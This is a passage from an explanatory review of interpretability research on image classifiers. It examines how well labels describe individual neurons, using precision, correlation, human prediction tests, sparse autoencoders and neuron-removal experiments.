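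No unit in the sample came close to separating one class from all the others. The best, another monarch unit, responded more strongly to 8% of the monarch images than to any image of another class.

The selectivity measure of Morcos and colleagues, which compares a unit's average activation for one class with its average for all other classes, made units look far more selective than precision did. Of the 2,239 units sampled in the second fully connected layer, 1,487 had a selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. For the unit with the highest selectivity, 0.94, only 11 of the 100 images that activated it most belonged to its preferred class.

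This happens because most images don't activate these units at all, so the average for the other classes is close to zero and a class can score well with only a slightly higher average. At the extreme, a unit that responds to only one image in the whole dataset has a perfect selectivity of 1 for that image's class. One real unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws.

### What people saw in the synthesised images

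Gale and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise anything in images synthesised to activate a unit. They used an image generator to make 100 pictures for each unit and asked at least five people per unit whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common.

In conv5, at least 80% of viewers said yes for only 4.3% of the neurons, or about eleven of the 256. They usually agreed on what the object was, but that object matched the class of the neuron's most activating photograph only about a third of the time. It never matched the class the neuron was most selective for. For example, people saw dogs in one neuron's images, and the photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the neuron was most selective for "monitor".

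The procedure worked much better in the output layer, where each unit represents a class. In that layer, 59% of units passed, and people's answers matched the class 95% of the time, so poor pictures alone don't explain the low figure for conv5. But the instructions told people to answer no if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a neuron whose pictures all showed fur, with no recognisable animal, would have failed.

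### Bus neurons in two other networks

Gale and colleagues next examined layers of a VGG-16 and two versions of GoogLeNet in which Network Dissection had labelled 49 neurons as bus detectors. They tested these neurons on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, including 300 of buses. Almost all the buses activated the neurons at least slightly, but so did many other things. The neuron with the highest IoU for buses in the ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet had no buses among the 100 images that activated it most. The most precise of the 49 neurons had 58 buses among its top 100.

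A random set of 100 photographs would contain 0.3 buses on average, so 58 is a very strong association, but it is still far below what most people would expect of a "bus detector". Gale and colleagues accept that the term has no fixed meaning, but suggest that a detector should at least respond strongly to most members of its category and to more members than non-members.

Some of the apparent mistakes may be correct responses. ImageNet gives each photograph a single class, so a response to a bus in the background of a picture labelled "traffic light" would count as a false alarm. This could lower precision, but it can't explain why the butterfly unit misses most butterflies at the strict threshold.

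A bigger limitation is that these tests used only class names as labels. Gale and colleagues think the butterfly unit responds to unknown features that are more common in monarchs than in other classes. If the feature were an orange-and-black pattern, the unit might detect that pattern well even though it detects butterflies poorly. The results are strong evidence against calling such units object detectors, but much weaker evidence against texture or part labels.

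### New pictures for an old label

A label that fits the images used to choose it may fail on new ones. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues tested this in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023), using a ResNet50V2 they had trained to recognise ten kinds of scene. They examined a fully connected layer of 64 units near the end of the network.

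A logic program proposed the labels by comparing, for each unit, the images that activated the unit strongly with those that barely activated it. The program searched about two million Wikipedia categories for the one, or the pair, that best separated the two groups. Each label was enough to sort more than 96% of those images correctly.

Dalal and colleagues then searched Google Images for each label and ran the results through the network. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of the pictures found for it activated the unit. Fourteen units had never been active, and only 20 of the other 50 labels were confirmed. The label "dishcloth, toaster" was 99.9% accurate on the original images, but only 16% of the pictures found for it activated the unit, compared with 39% of the pictures found for other labels.

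Even among the labels that passed, some predicted the unit's activity much better than others.

| Label | Its own pictures that activated the unit | Other pictures that activated it |
|---|---|---|
| open fireplace, coffee table | 81% | 15% |
| mountain, bushes | 100% | 25% |
| crosswalk | 91% | 29% |
| building, dome | 90% | 78% |
| central reservation | 98% | 85% |

("Building, dome" was the program's second choice for its unit. The first choice, "building", did no better, at 81% and 73%.)

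The rule for confirming a label doesn't use the last column, so "crosswalk" and "building, dome" pass equally easily. But an active crosswalk unit multiplies the odds that the picture shows a crosswalk by about three (91 / 29), while an active building unit multiplies the odds of a domed building by only about 1.2.

If only one photograph in 100 showed a crosswalk, about 3% of the photographs that activated the crosswalk unit would contain one. Dalal and colleagues also ran significance tests, and 19 of the 20 confirmed first-choice labels passed, including "central reservation". A significant result means the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be small.

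The choice of pictures complicates the comparison. Some of the other labels were "road, car" and "fire hydrant", and searches for these may well return photographs that include crosswalks. Most of the crosswalk pictures that failed to activate the unit were computer-generated, unlike the photographs used in training. The activation threshold is also unclear. The paper gives it as 80% of the unit's maximum, which would be 8.72 for the crosswalk unit, but reports an average activation of only 4.17 for the crosswalk pictures. The percentages make more sense if they count every picture that activated the unit at all.

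### Pictures generated from the label

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, used an image generator instead of a search engine. They generated 50 pictures for each label and compared the neuron's responses to them with its responses to ordinary photographs. Their main score, the AUC, is the probability that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen photograph does, so 0.5 is chance level.

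They first checked the method on output units, where the correct label is known. Correct labels scored at least 0.98 on average in four networks, and random labels scored between 0.44 and 0.49. They then compared three labelling methods on 50 late neurons in each of several networks. One was INVERT, a 2023 method that picks the dataset category a neuron best separates from the rest.

| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
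|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

INVERT has an advantage here because it selects its labels using the same kind of score. MILAN is at a disadvantage because its labels are often phrases such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which an image generator can hardly turn into representative pictures. A low score could therefore mean that the label is wrong or only that it is hard to depict. This matters for textures and patterns, whose labels are often adjectives or vague phrases.

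Even when a label has a high score, many ordinary photographs can activate the neuron more than a picture generated from the label does. With an AUC of 0.95, an average of 5% of them do, which would be 2,500 photographs in ImageNet's validation set.

### Testing the tests

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen and colleagues, tests measures for scoring labels by spoiling a correct label in two ways. The missing-labels test removes the label from a random half of the images that have it, which imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "poodle" for a neuron that responds to all dogs. The extra-labels test adds the label to random images until twice as many have it, which imitates a label that is too broad, such as "animal". A good measure should give the spoiled label a lower score than the correct one in both tests.

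Suppose a neuron is active on exactly 100 of 1,000 images, and all of them fit the correct label.

| Images that have the label | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Only 50 of them | 50% | 100% | 95% | 0.69 |
| All 100 and 100 others | 100% | 50% | 90% | 0.67 |

Recall does not detect the first error, and precision does not detect the second. Accuracy, the share of all images on which the label and the neuron agree, drops in this example but would hardly change for a rarer concept. If only 10 images in 10,000 fitted the label, removing half of them would lower accuracy by 0.05 percentage points.

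Oikarinen and colleagues applied both tests to 18 measures, using idealised neurons and real units from vision and language models. A measure passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in every test. The table gives that percentage for real units. (The paper uses the names "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because it treats the label as predicting the neuron. The names below follow the definitions above.)

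| Measure | Score fell when half the labels were missing | Score fell when the labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99% | 0% |
| Recall | 46% | 100% |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 53% | 100% |
| Difference in average activation | 60% | 99% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |

Voting on top-activating images measures only precision, so it can't detect a label that is too broad. CoSy's two scores, AUC and the difference in average activation, can't detect a label that is too narrow. If a neuron responds to all dogs, pictures of poodles would strongly activate it, so "poodle" would score about as well as "dog". Generating the pictures from the label makes this worse, because it never produces the other dogs that would expose the mistake.

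Five of the measures passed, including IoU and correlation. Correlation passes because errors in either direction lower it, however rare the concept is. When the label and the neuron's activity are both rare and either on or off, the correlation is close to the square root of the product of precision and recall, so the many images that neither fit the label nor activate the neuron barely affect it.

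At the strict threshold, the butterfly unit has a precision of 98% and a recall of 5%, so the same formula gives a correlation of about 0.22. A label can therefore have a correlation near 0.2 and still look almost perfect on the top-activating images.

Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement, but correlation also did best in a second comparison. Using units whose correct labels were known, Oikarinen and colleagues checked whether each measure ranked those labels above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, correlation averaged 0.88, and the measure equivalent to voting on top images averaged 0.67.

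### How accurate are current labels?

Measuring a correlation properly means asking people about every image, which would cost about $600 for one label on ImageNet's validation set. *Beyond Top Activations* reduced this to $2.16 by choosing informative images and pooling the raters' answers. At that price, it could score five labelling methods on its 200 neurons from the last stage of ResNet-50 and the last block of ViT-B/16. All five methods had low average correlations.

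| Labelling method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, limited to one concept | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| INVERT | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| MAIA | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The researchers think Linear Explanations did best because it was the only one of the five methods designed to fit the whole range of activations. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, which use language models, concentrate on strong activations. Their labels were often too specific and varied more in quality, though MAIA sometimes produced the best label, such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" for one ResNet-50 neuron. Both methods used models from 2024, so current models might do better, but a better model won't fix overly specific labels if the method still relies mainly on the images that activate a neuron most strongly.

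Linear Explanations' lead is less certain than the table suggests. The method used SigLIP to choose its labels, and these scores also used SigLIP's estimates of what each image contained. When the researchers instead assumed the same 5% prior probability for every image, Linear Explanations scored 0.13 on ResNet-50 and 0.10 on the transformer, while CLIP-Dissect scored 0.10 and 0.09. Neither difference was statistically significant.

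Rater errors lower all these scores but can't fully explain why they are low. In a separate automatic test that used SigLIP instead of raters, Linear Explanations still averaged only 0.24 and 0.30. Of the two older methods in the same test, Network Dissection scored 0.12 on ResNet-50 and 0.03 on the transformer, and MILAN scored 0.09 and 0.02. The transformer comparison is somewhat unfair to these two methods, because both are designed for a map of activations and the transformer's neurons gave only one number per image.

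### A bad label or a neuron with no good label

A low correlation could mean that the label is poor or that the neuron is hard to describe, and the correlation alone doesn't show which. Paulo and Belrose (2026) raise this objection in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* about language-model features, which researchers also judge by how well a written explanation predicts their activations. A clear feature with a careless explanation could get the same score as an unclear feature with the best possible explanation.

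Both problems seem to occur in image classifiers. The methods in *Beyond Top Activations* produced labels with different scores for the same neurons, so at least some of the labels could have been better. But one of the ResNet-50 neurons responds to both trains and invertebrates, and no ordinary short phrase would cover both. None of the ResNet-50 neurons had a very high correlation. Several of the transformer's neurons scored above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to Alpine ibex and other mountain goats, so the method can give a fairly high score when a neuron has one clear subject.

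A longer description helps if it is well chosen. In the automatic test, letting Linear Explanations combine several concepts raised its average score from 0.24 to 0.38 on ResNet-50 and from 0.30 to 0.35 on the transformer. But another method, which divides the neuron's activations into five bands and describes each band separately, reached only 0.15 on ResNet-50 with up to fifteen concepts per neuron.

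### Labels as handles

Few people who call a neuron a "dog's head" neuron would claim that the label predicts every activation. They may want only a short name that helps them find the neuron again and suggests what to test next. Such a name needs high precision at the neuron's highest activations, but poor recall may not matter much.

*SuperActivators* (2025) gives this view some support. It examined directions, combinations of neurons that researchers fit to a known concept. The models studied included a language model that can process images. Many patches of a car did not strongly activate the "car" direction, and patches of other things sometimes did, but the strongest activations reliably indicated that a car was present. A single neuron's concept isn't known in advance, so this result doesn't show that the neuron's weaker responses are just noise.

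Labels with low correlations can also be useful for finding neurons. *Beyond Top Activations* used each method's labels to search ResNet-50 for neurons that could recognise classes from other datasets. For each new class, it took the neuron whose label was closest in meaning and measured how often that neuron responded more to a picture of the class than to a picture of another. With labels from Linear Explanations, this happened 79% of the time for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 73% of the time for the scenes in Places, where chance would give 50%. The methods with the most accurate labels also tended to find the neurons that best recognised the new classes.

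A label is much less useful for showing what a neuron does not do. Someone investigating how ResNet-50 recognises huskies might skip the neuron labelled "snowmobile", which also responds weakly to dogs, and miss part of the explanation.

The weaker responses also affect the network's output. Oikarinen and Weng tested how well labels could replace real activations. By their measure of the effect on the network, Linear Explanations did more than three times as well as earlier labels. Those earlier labels might still be useful names for neurons, but they leave out much of what the neurons contribute.

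### Early texture neurons

All 200 neurons in the crowd study came from late layers, where most labels name objects. The methods may rank differently on the texture and colour neurons of early layers. The researchers suggest that Network Dissection might do better there because its concept list includes more suitable words.

CoSy also tested earlier layers, using 50 neurons from each of the four stages of a ResNet-18. Scores were generally lower in the earlier stages for every labelling method, although the drop was less clear in AUC than in the difference in average activation. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT still did well in all four stages, while MILAN often scored close to chance.

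In Dreyer and colleagues' test, by contrast, CLIP-Dissect's labels for early neurons were little or no better than random ones. This may be because Kopf and colleagues compared pictures of the label with ordinary photographs, whereas Dreyer and colleagues compared them with pictures of other concepts. If an early neuron responds to any sharp, detailed close-up, pictures generated from "lace" could easily activate it more than ordinary photographs do, but so could pictures generated from "gravel" or "basket". The label "lace" would then pass Kopf and colleagues' test but fail Dreyer and colleagues' test.

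Both tests also reduce a neuron's response to one number per image, which can hide a stripe neuron's strong response to something small, such as a striped tie. A fairer test would compare activations with the contents of small patches of each image.

Cammarata and colleagues came closest to such a test when they sorted images for one curve neuron by hand. For most early texture neurons, the main human evidence is still the kind Zhou and colleagues collected, where raters saw top-activating patches and voted on labels. Those votes measure precision but not how many striped surfaces a "stripes" neuron misses.

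## Is a single neuron the right thing to label?

Testing people with example images instead of a written label helps to distinguish a neuron with a bad label from one that has no single subject to name. If people can look at images that activate a neuron and predict its response to a new photograph, the neuron follows a pattern they can recognise, whether or not they can name it.

### Predicting a response without a label

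Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues devised such a test for InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw up to nine example images that activated a neuron very strongly on one side of the screen, and examples that activated it as little as possible on the other. The examples were either photographs or synthesised images. In the middle were two new photographs, one from each extreme, and participants had to pick the one that activated the neuron strongly.

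Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesised examples and 92% of the time with photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline. They also answered faster and more confidently with photographs. Without any examples, they did little better than chance (50%).

Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. If a person knows the answer in a fraction k of the trials and guesses in the rest, the score is k + (1 − k) / 2. By this formula, a score of 82% means knowing the answer 64% of the time, and 92% means knowing it 84% of the time.

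Participants who knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. Neurons that researchers had picked out as especially clear were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference could be due to chance. The number of examples mattered more. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, their scores fell to 73% with a photograph and 65% with a synthesised image.

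Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, gave the task to online workers for 767 neurons in nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all their quality checks. With photographs as examples, workers scored about 80% on all nine networks. They did slightly worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer than on GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. These results did not support the researchers' idea that larger networks might be easier to understand because a network with more neurons has less need to use one neuron for several things.

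In most of the networks, depth made little difference to how well people predicted neurons. The exceptions were two networks trained on images with captions, in which people predicted late neurons clearly better than early ones.

These scores come from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs are at the extremes of the neuron's range. The researchers repeated it with less extreme photographs for ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on captions. Scores dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, where a photograph still activates the neuron more than 99 out of 100 others do, and with synthesised examples they fell almost to chance. The neurons people found easiest at first were not reliably the ones they could still predict in the harder versions.

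The harder test would be unfair if strong and moderate responses had different causes, because the examples would illustrate only the strong ones. The researchers looked for separate groups of activations but found that the values tapered off smoothly, although a smooth curve can't rule out a mixture of causes. The test's result fits the low correlations that labels get over a neuron's whole range. Better wording alone won't fix those labels if people can't predict the moderate responses even from the examples alone.

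Participants can also answer correctly without recognising the feature. *Local vs Distributed Representations* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) shows a trial in which the weakly activating images make it obvious that the neuron does not detect monkeys. One of the two new photographs shows a monkey, so a participant can choose the other without knowing what the neuron responds to. Similarly, a neuron that responds to fish scales might have fish among its strongest images and dogs among its weakest. A participant who thinks it responds to fish will still answer correctly, so the test can't show whether the neuron detects a texture (the scales) or a part (the fins).

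### A score for every neuron

Testing people on every neuron in GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's estimate. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program trained to judge how similar two images look to people. Their Machine Interpretability Score uses the probability that the program would choose correctly:

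p = σ(α · [(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))])

Here q⁺ and q⁻ are the strongly and weakly activating new photographs, E⁺ and E⁻ are the two sets of examples, and s is the average similarity between a photograph and a set. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, and α controls how confident the program is.

Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.60 to the strong examples and 0.30 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.40. The differences are 0.30 and −0.05, so the value in square brackets is 0.35. With α = 6, p is σ(2.1), or about 0.89. The neuron's score is the average of p over 20 such trials.

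For individual neurons, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with the results from people, close to the limit of about 0.82 set by noise in the human data. The score also predicted how well people would do on neurons that nobody had tested. The researchers selected the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring untested neurons in two networks, and new participants did much better on the high-scoring ones.

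They then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower (correlation about −0.5). The networks differed mostly in their lowest-scoring neurons, and some had a distinct group of neurons that scored only slightly above chance.

Scores were high in the first layers, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose steadily after that, and dropped again in the last tenth. Wider layers also tended to score higher. The differences between depths were small, which may be why the study of 767 neurons mostly missed them.

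A high score does not mean that a neuron is useful. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 for 100 passes through ImageNet, and the average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined as the network became more accurate. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as colour detectors, and later replaces many of them with ones that are harder to recognise. Even before training, the neurons scored above chance, apparently because many depended on colour.

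### Rotating a layer

If a layer has 256 neurons, each image gives it 256 activations, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in a space with 256 axes. Every weighted mixture of neurons is a direction in that space, and a single neuron is a direction along one axis. Earlier research reported that random mixtures were as meaningful as single neurons. If that were true, there would be no particular reason to label single neurons rather than mixtures.

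Zhou and colleagues tested this with Network Dissection on conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places. They rotated the axes at random, which replaced the 256 neurons with 256 mixtures that together held the same information. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops, and the number also fell when they rotated the axes in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

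The rotation barely changed accuracy once the researchers retrained the later layers, which can learn to work with the mixtures. The network with the rotated conv5 classified 51.7% of images correctly, compared with 51.9% for one with the original conv5. Training had produced neurons that match concepts even though the network could classify images about as accurately without them.

A likely reason is that the network sets negative values to zero separately for each neuron. Suppose a layer has to pass on the strength of a wheel, w, and the strength of stripes, t. With one neuron for each, both values get through. If one neuron instead carries w + t and the other carries t − w, a wheel of strength 1 with no stripes gives 1 and −1, which becomes 1 and 0. A wheel and stripes both at strength 0.5 also give 1 and 0, so the later layers receive the same values in both cases. *Identifying Interpretable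 Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) gives a more formal version of this argument.

The strength of the effect depends on how the network was trained. Batch normalisation, a common technique that keeps the activations in each layer on a similar scale, left AlexNet with far fewer concept detectors, though its accuracy was about the same. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the technique lets the network rotate its axes more easily during training. Batch normalisation can't remove the effect entirely, since ResNets use it and still matched more concepts than AlexNet.

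### Neurons with several subjects

The rotation test shows that neurons are better things to label than random mixtures of neurons, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Zhou and colleagues show one neuron in GoogLeNet that responds to horses and dogs, and another that responds to white oval objects and jets. Each pair might share a shape, but the trains and invertebrates that activate one neuron in ResNet-50 have no obvious connection.

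The usual explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things is superposition. A network may need to represent more features than it has neurons, so it stores them as overlapping combinations of neurons. If so, some combinations should be easier to interpret than single neurons.

Colin and colleagues tested this with people, starting from 80 neurons spread across ResNet-50. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most strongly and recorded the activations of the whole layer in a table, A. They then used a method called CRAFT to approximate the table with ten directions:

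A ≈ Z · Dᵀ

Each column of D is a direction, Z records how strongly each image uses each direction, and neither matrix contains negative numbers. Of the ten directions, the researchers kept the one that was most often the strongest across the 300 images. One group of people did the prediction task for the neurons, and another did it for the directions.

| Version of the task | Neurons | Learned directions |
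|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Weak examples from similar classes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Photographs combined with synthesised images | 74.1% | 80.0% |

The second version was meant to prevent people from answering by ruling out monkeys. The researchers chose weakly activating images from the same classes as the strongly activating ones, or from related classes where that wasn't possible. Scores for neurons in the last stage of the network were noticeably lower than in the standard version. But the overall gap between neurons and directions did not grow by a statistically significant amount, and the researchers think the control worked only partly.

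The advantage of the directions increased with depth in all three versions. The network also seemed to rely more on directions than on neurons, since setting a direction's activation to zero lowered the class score more than setting a neuron's to zero, except in the first of the four stages. This comparison somewhat favours the directions, because a direction can combine the activity of many neurons, so removing it takes away more of what the layer passes on.

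Klindt and colleagues found that directions had an advantage over single neurons even in an early layer. They used a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and grouped its activations into clusters, each of which defined a direction. By an automatic measure, the five images that most activated a direction were more alike than the five that most activated a neuron. In an automated version of the prediction task, the advantage of directions was largest when the program compared images by colour alone and smallest when it compared them by class. The advantage in this early layer may therefore come largely from colour. No people judged these directions, and the automatic measure agreed only moderately with human choices on earlier data.

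### Better than random, worse than learned

The rotation test and Colin and colleagues' result are compatible because the test compares neurons with random mixtures, while Colin and colleagues compare them with learned directions. Neurons can be better than random mixtures and still be worse than learned directions. For example, one neuron might respond to horses and dogs, and another to snow and dogs.

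| Image | First neuron | Second neuron | Random mixture: 0.8 × first + 0.6 × second | Learned direction: first + second − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Snow | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |

Each neuron responds to two of the three things, the random mixture responds to all three, and the learned direction responds only to dogs. In a real layer, a random mixture combines hundreds of neurons, so it is usually even less specific.

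Storing three things in two neurons can also cause errors. In the example, a horse standing in snow activates both neurons exactly as a dog does, so the learned direction would wrongly indicate a dog. Superposition therefore works best for things that rarely appear together.

### Sparse autoencoders in vision models

CRAFT took one neuron at a time and found directions for the images that activated it most strongly, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns a set of features for a whole layer. In InceptionV1, Gorton's autoencoders found features for curves at angles that no neuron detected.

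*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to several layers of a CLIP vision transformer. Its MonoSemanticity score measures how consistently a unit responds to one subject. The score is the average similarity over every pair of images in a large set, with each pair weighted by the product of the unit's activations on its two images. A second network, DINOv2, supplies the similarities.

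In every layer tested, the best original unit scored 0.01. With an autoencoder that had no more features than the layer had units, the best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86. With 64 times as many features as units, the best score reached 1.00. When 71 online workers compared the top images for pairs of units and chose the more focused set, the majority picked the higher-scoring unit in 79% of cases, and in 93.5% of cases where the two scores were very different.

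The contrast between 0.01 and 1.00 exaggerates the difference a person would see. The method rescales each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1. If an original unit's values are spread evenly around the middle of its range, an ordinary image gets about 0.5, and a pair of ordinary images has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. There are so many of these pairs that they outweigh the strongest images, however similar those are. An autoencoder feature is at zero on most images, so those pairs have no weight. A unit therefore scores higher if it is inactive on most images. This helps with labelling, because there are fewer weak responses that the label doesn't cover, but a low score doesn't show that an original unit's strongest images had little in common.

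The table of scores also lists only the best unit of each kind, so it doesn't show how a typical feature scores. A score of 1.00 could come from a feature that responds to just a few near-identical photographs.

The original units were dimensions of the running total to which each transformer block adds its output, not neurons in the sense used here. The network does not set negative values in this total to zero, which removes one reason to expect single units to be meaningful. The comparison is weaker evidence about the expanded feed-forward values that Ghiasi and colleagues studied.

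Other tests have been less favourable to autoencoders. In an exploratory test, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found no systematic difference in the Machine Interpretability Score between two kinds of autoencoder and an original layer. The score uses only the extremes of a unit's range, so it misses any improvement among weaker responses. Klindt and colleagues found that directions from their clusters scored higher than those from a sparse autoencoder.

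Even a clearer unit can be hard to label, as the spider-web and water-surface features from the 2026 studies show.

Features have an advantage: researchers can adjust them to test their effect. The CLIP study did this by changing a single feature inside the image encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. This could make the model describe something that was not in the picture or leave out something that was.

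### Removing neurons from a scene classifier

Removing neurons tests their effect in a similar way. Bau and colleagues removed neurons from the last convolutional layer of their scene-trained VGG-16 and measured how well the network could tell each scene class from all the others. Guessing would score 50%.

The four neurons that mattered most for ski resorts had the labels "snow", "mountain", "house" and "tree". Removing them lowered the score for ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important neurons, out of 512, lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. With only those 20 neurons, the network still scored 77.7% on ski resorts, although it could recognise almost nothing else. Other classes followed the same pattern, with an average score of 53.0% after the removal of each class's 20 most important neurons.

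The four labels suit a ski resort, but such connections are easy to find once we know which neurons matter. Zhou and colleagues set a harder test in their 2018 removal study, which used AlexNet. They trained a program to predict which scene class would lose the most accuracy if they removed a neuron, based on how well that neuron matched each concept. On neurons from networks it had not seen, the program was right 38.7% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes. We can therefore learn a good deal about how the network uses a neuron from what it responds to, although the program was still wrong for most neurons.

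Removing a neuron also tended to harm particular classes more than removing a random direction did. This is further evidence that the network's own axes are special. Removing a waterfall neuron reduced accuracy on waterfalls by 50%, and removing a wheel neuron from an AlexNet trained on ImageNet did the most harm to classes of things with wheels.

Training affects how much information is concentrated in single neurons. Another AlexNet was trained with half of its conv5 neurons switched off at random at each step. After training, removing any one neuron from that layer lowered accuracy on individual classes much less than in the original network, and fewer neurons matched a concept. Overall accuracy was 2% lower.

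A small effect from removing one neuron can be misleading because other neurons may carry the same information. *Selectivity considered harmful* makes this objection and proposes a different test.

### Training against selectivity

*Selectivity considered harmful* describes networks trained with an extra term in the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − α · average selectivity

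The selectivity measure is the one Morcos and colleagues used. A negative α penalises neurons that favour one class, and a positive α rewards them.

In a ResNet-18 trained on a small version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty on selectivity reduced its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty cut selectivity to about a third of its original level and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, selectivity could be cut to a twentieth of its original level with a loss of about two percentage points in accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy much more, and in the ResNet-18 the strongest reward reduced it to about 25%.

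The penalty might have simply moved selectivity from single neurons into combinations of them. To check, the researchers looked for the most class-selective combinations they could find in each layer. These also became less selective overall, but hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. Combinations of neurons near the output therefore still carried information about the class, and, as in the rotation test, the late layers did not need single neurons to carry it.

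The timing of the penalty matters in a larger network. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed a ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity at first rose sharply in all four stages of the network, then fell quickly in the first three and stayed high in the last. Suppressing selectivity in the early and middle stages from the start of training reduced final accuracy, but suppressing it after the first five passes through the data made little difference.

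The researchers also removed neurons in order of selectivity. This did less damage than removing neurons at random in the first three stages but more in the last stage, so the finished network does depend on class-selective neurons near the output.

A neuron can have high class selectivity without singling out one class, as the unit for maypoles and chainsaws showed. Suppose a wheel neuron's activation averages 1 on each of 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 0 on the rest. Its average over all classes except its favourite is 49 / 999, or about 0.05, so its selectivity is (1 − 0.05) / (1 + 0.05), or about 0.90. A texture neuron that responds equally to half of the classes, and not to the rest, would score only 0.33. A penalty on selectivity would therefore penalize the wheel neuron more, and the finding that networks can do without selectivity applies more to neurons for object parts in late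 layers than to neurons for common textures.

### Early textures and late parts

The case for labelling a single neuron is fairly good for a stripe neuron in an early layer. In Colin and colleagues' experiments, learned directions had their smallest advantage over neurons in the early layers, and in the first stage the network did not rely on them more than on neurons. Machine Interpretability Scores are also high in the first layers. The main problem is that a list of labelled neurons leaves out some features, such as the curves that have no neuron of their own.

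Removal experiments are less informative for a neuron whose feature many later neurons can use. Removing a stripe neuron, for example, might slightly affect the scores for zebras, awnings and deckchairs without causing a large loss in any one class. Measuring the effect on later neurons would be a better test than measuring the change in class scores.

By contrast, removing a wheel neuron in a late layer can clearly harm recognition of the expected classes, which supports its label. But learned directions have their largest advantage over single neurons in the deepest layers, so the neuron is more likely to respond to other things as well, and other neurons may carry part of the information about wheels. Bau and colleagues ran their removal experiments on the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, where neurons matched 22 different parts and 51 different objects. Two layers before the end, neurons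 matched more parts (25) but fewer objects (28).

Removing a neuron also doesn't show whether it detects a part or a texture unless the test includes altered images. A neuron that responds to spokes and rubber in any arrangement would be just as useful for recognising bicycles as one that responds to whole wheels, and removing either would make the classifier worse at recognising the same classes. A researcher could measure the effect of removing the neuron on ordinary photographs of bicycles and on photographs with the wheels cut up and rearranged. If the neuron detects whole wheels, removing it should have much less effect on the rearranged photographs.
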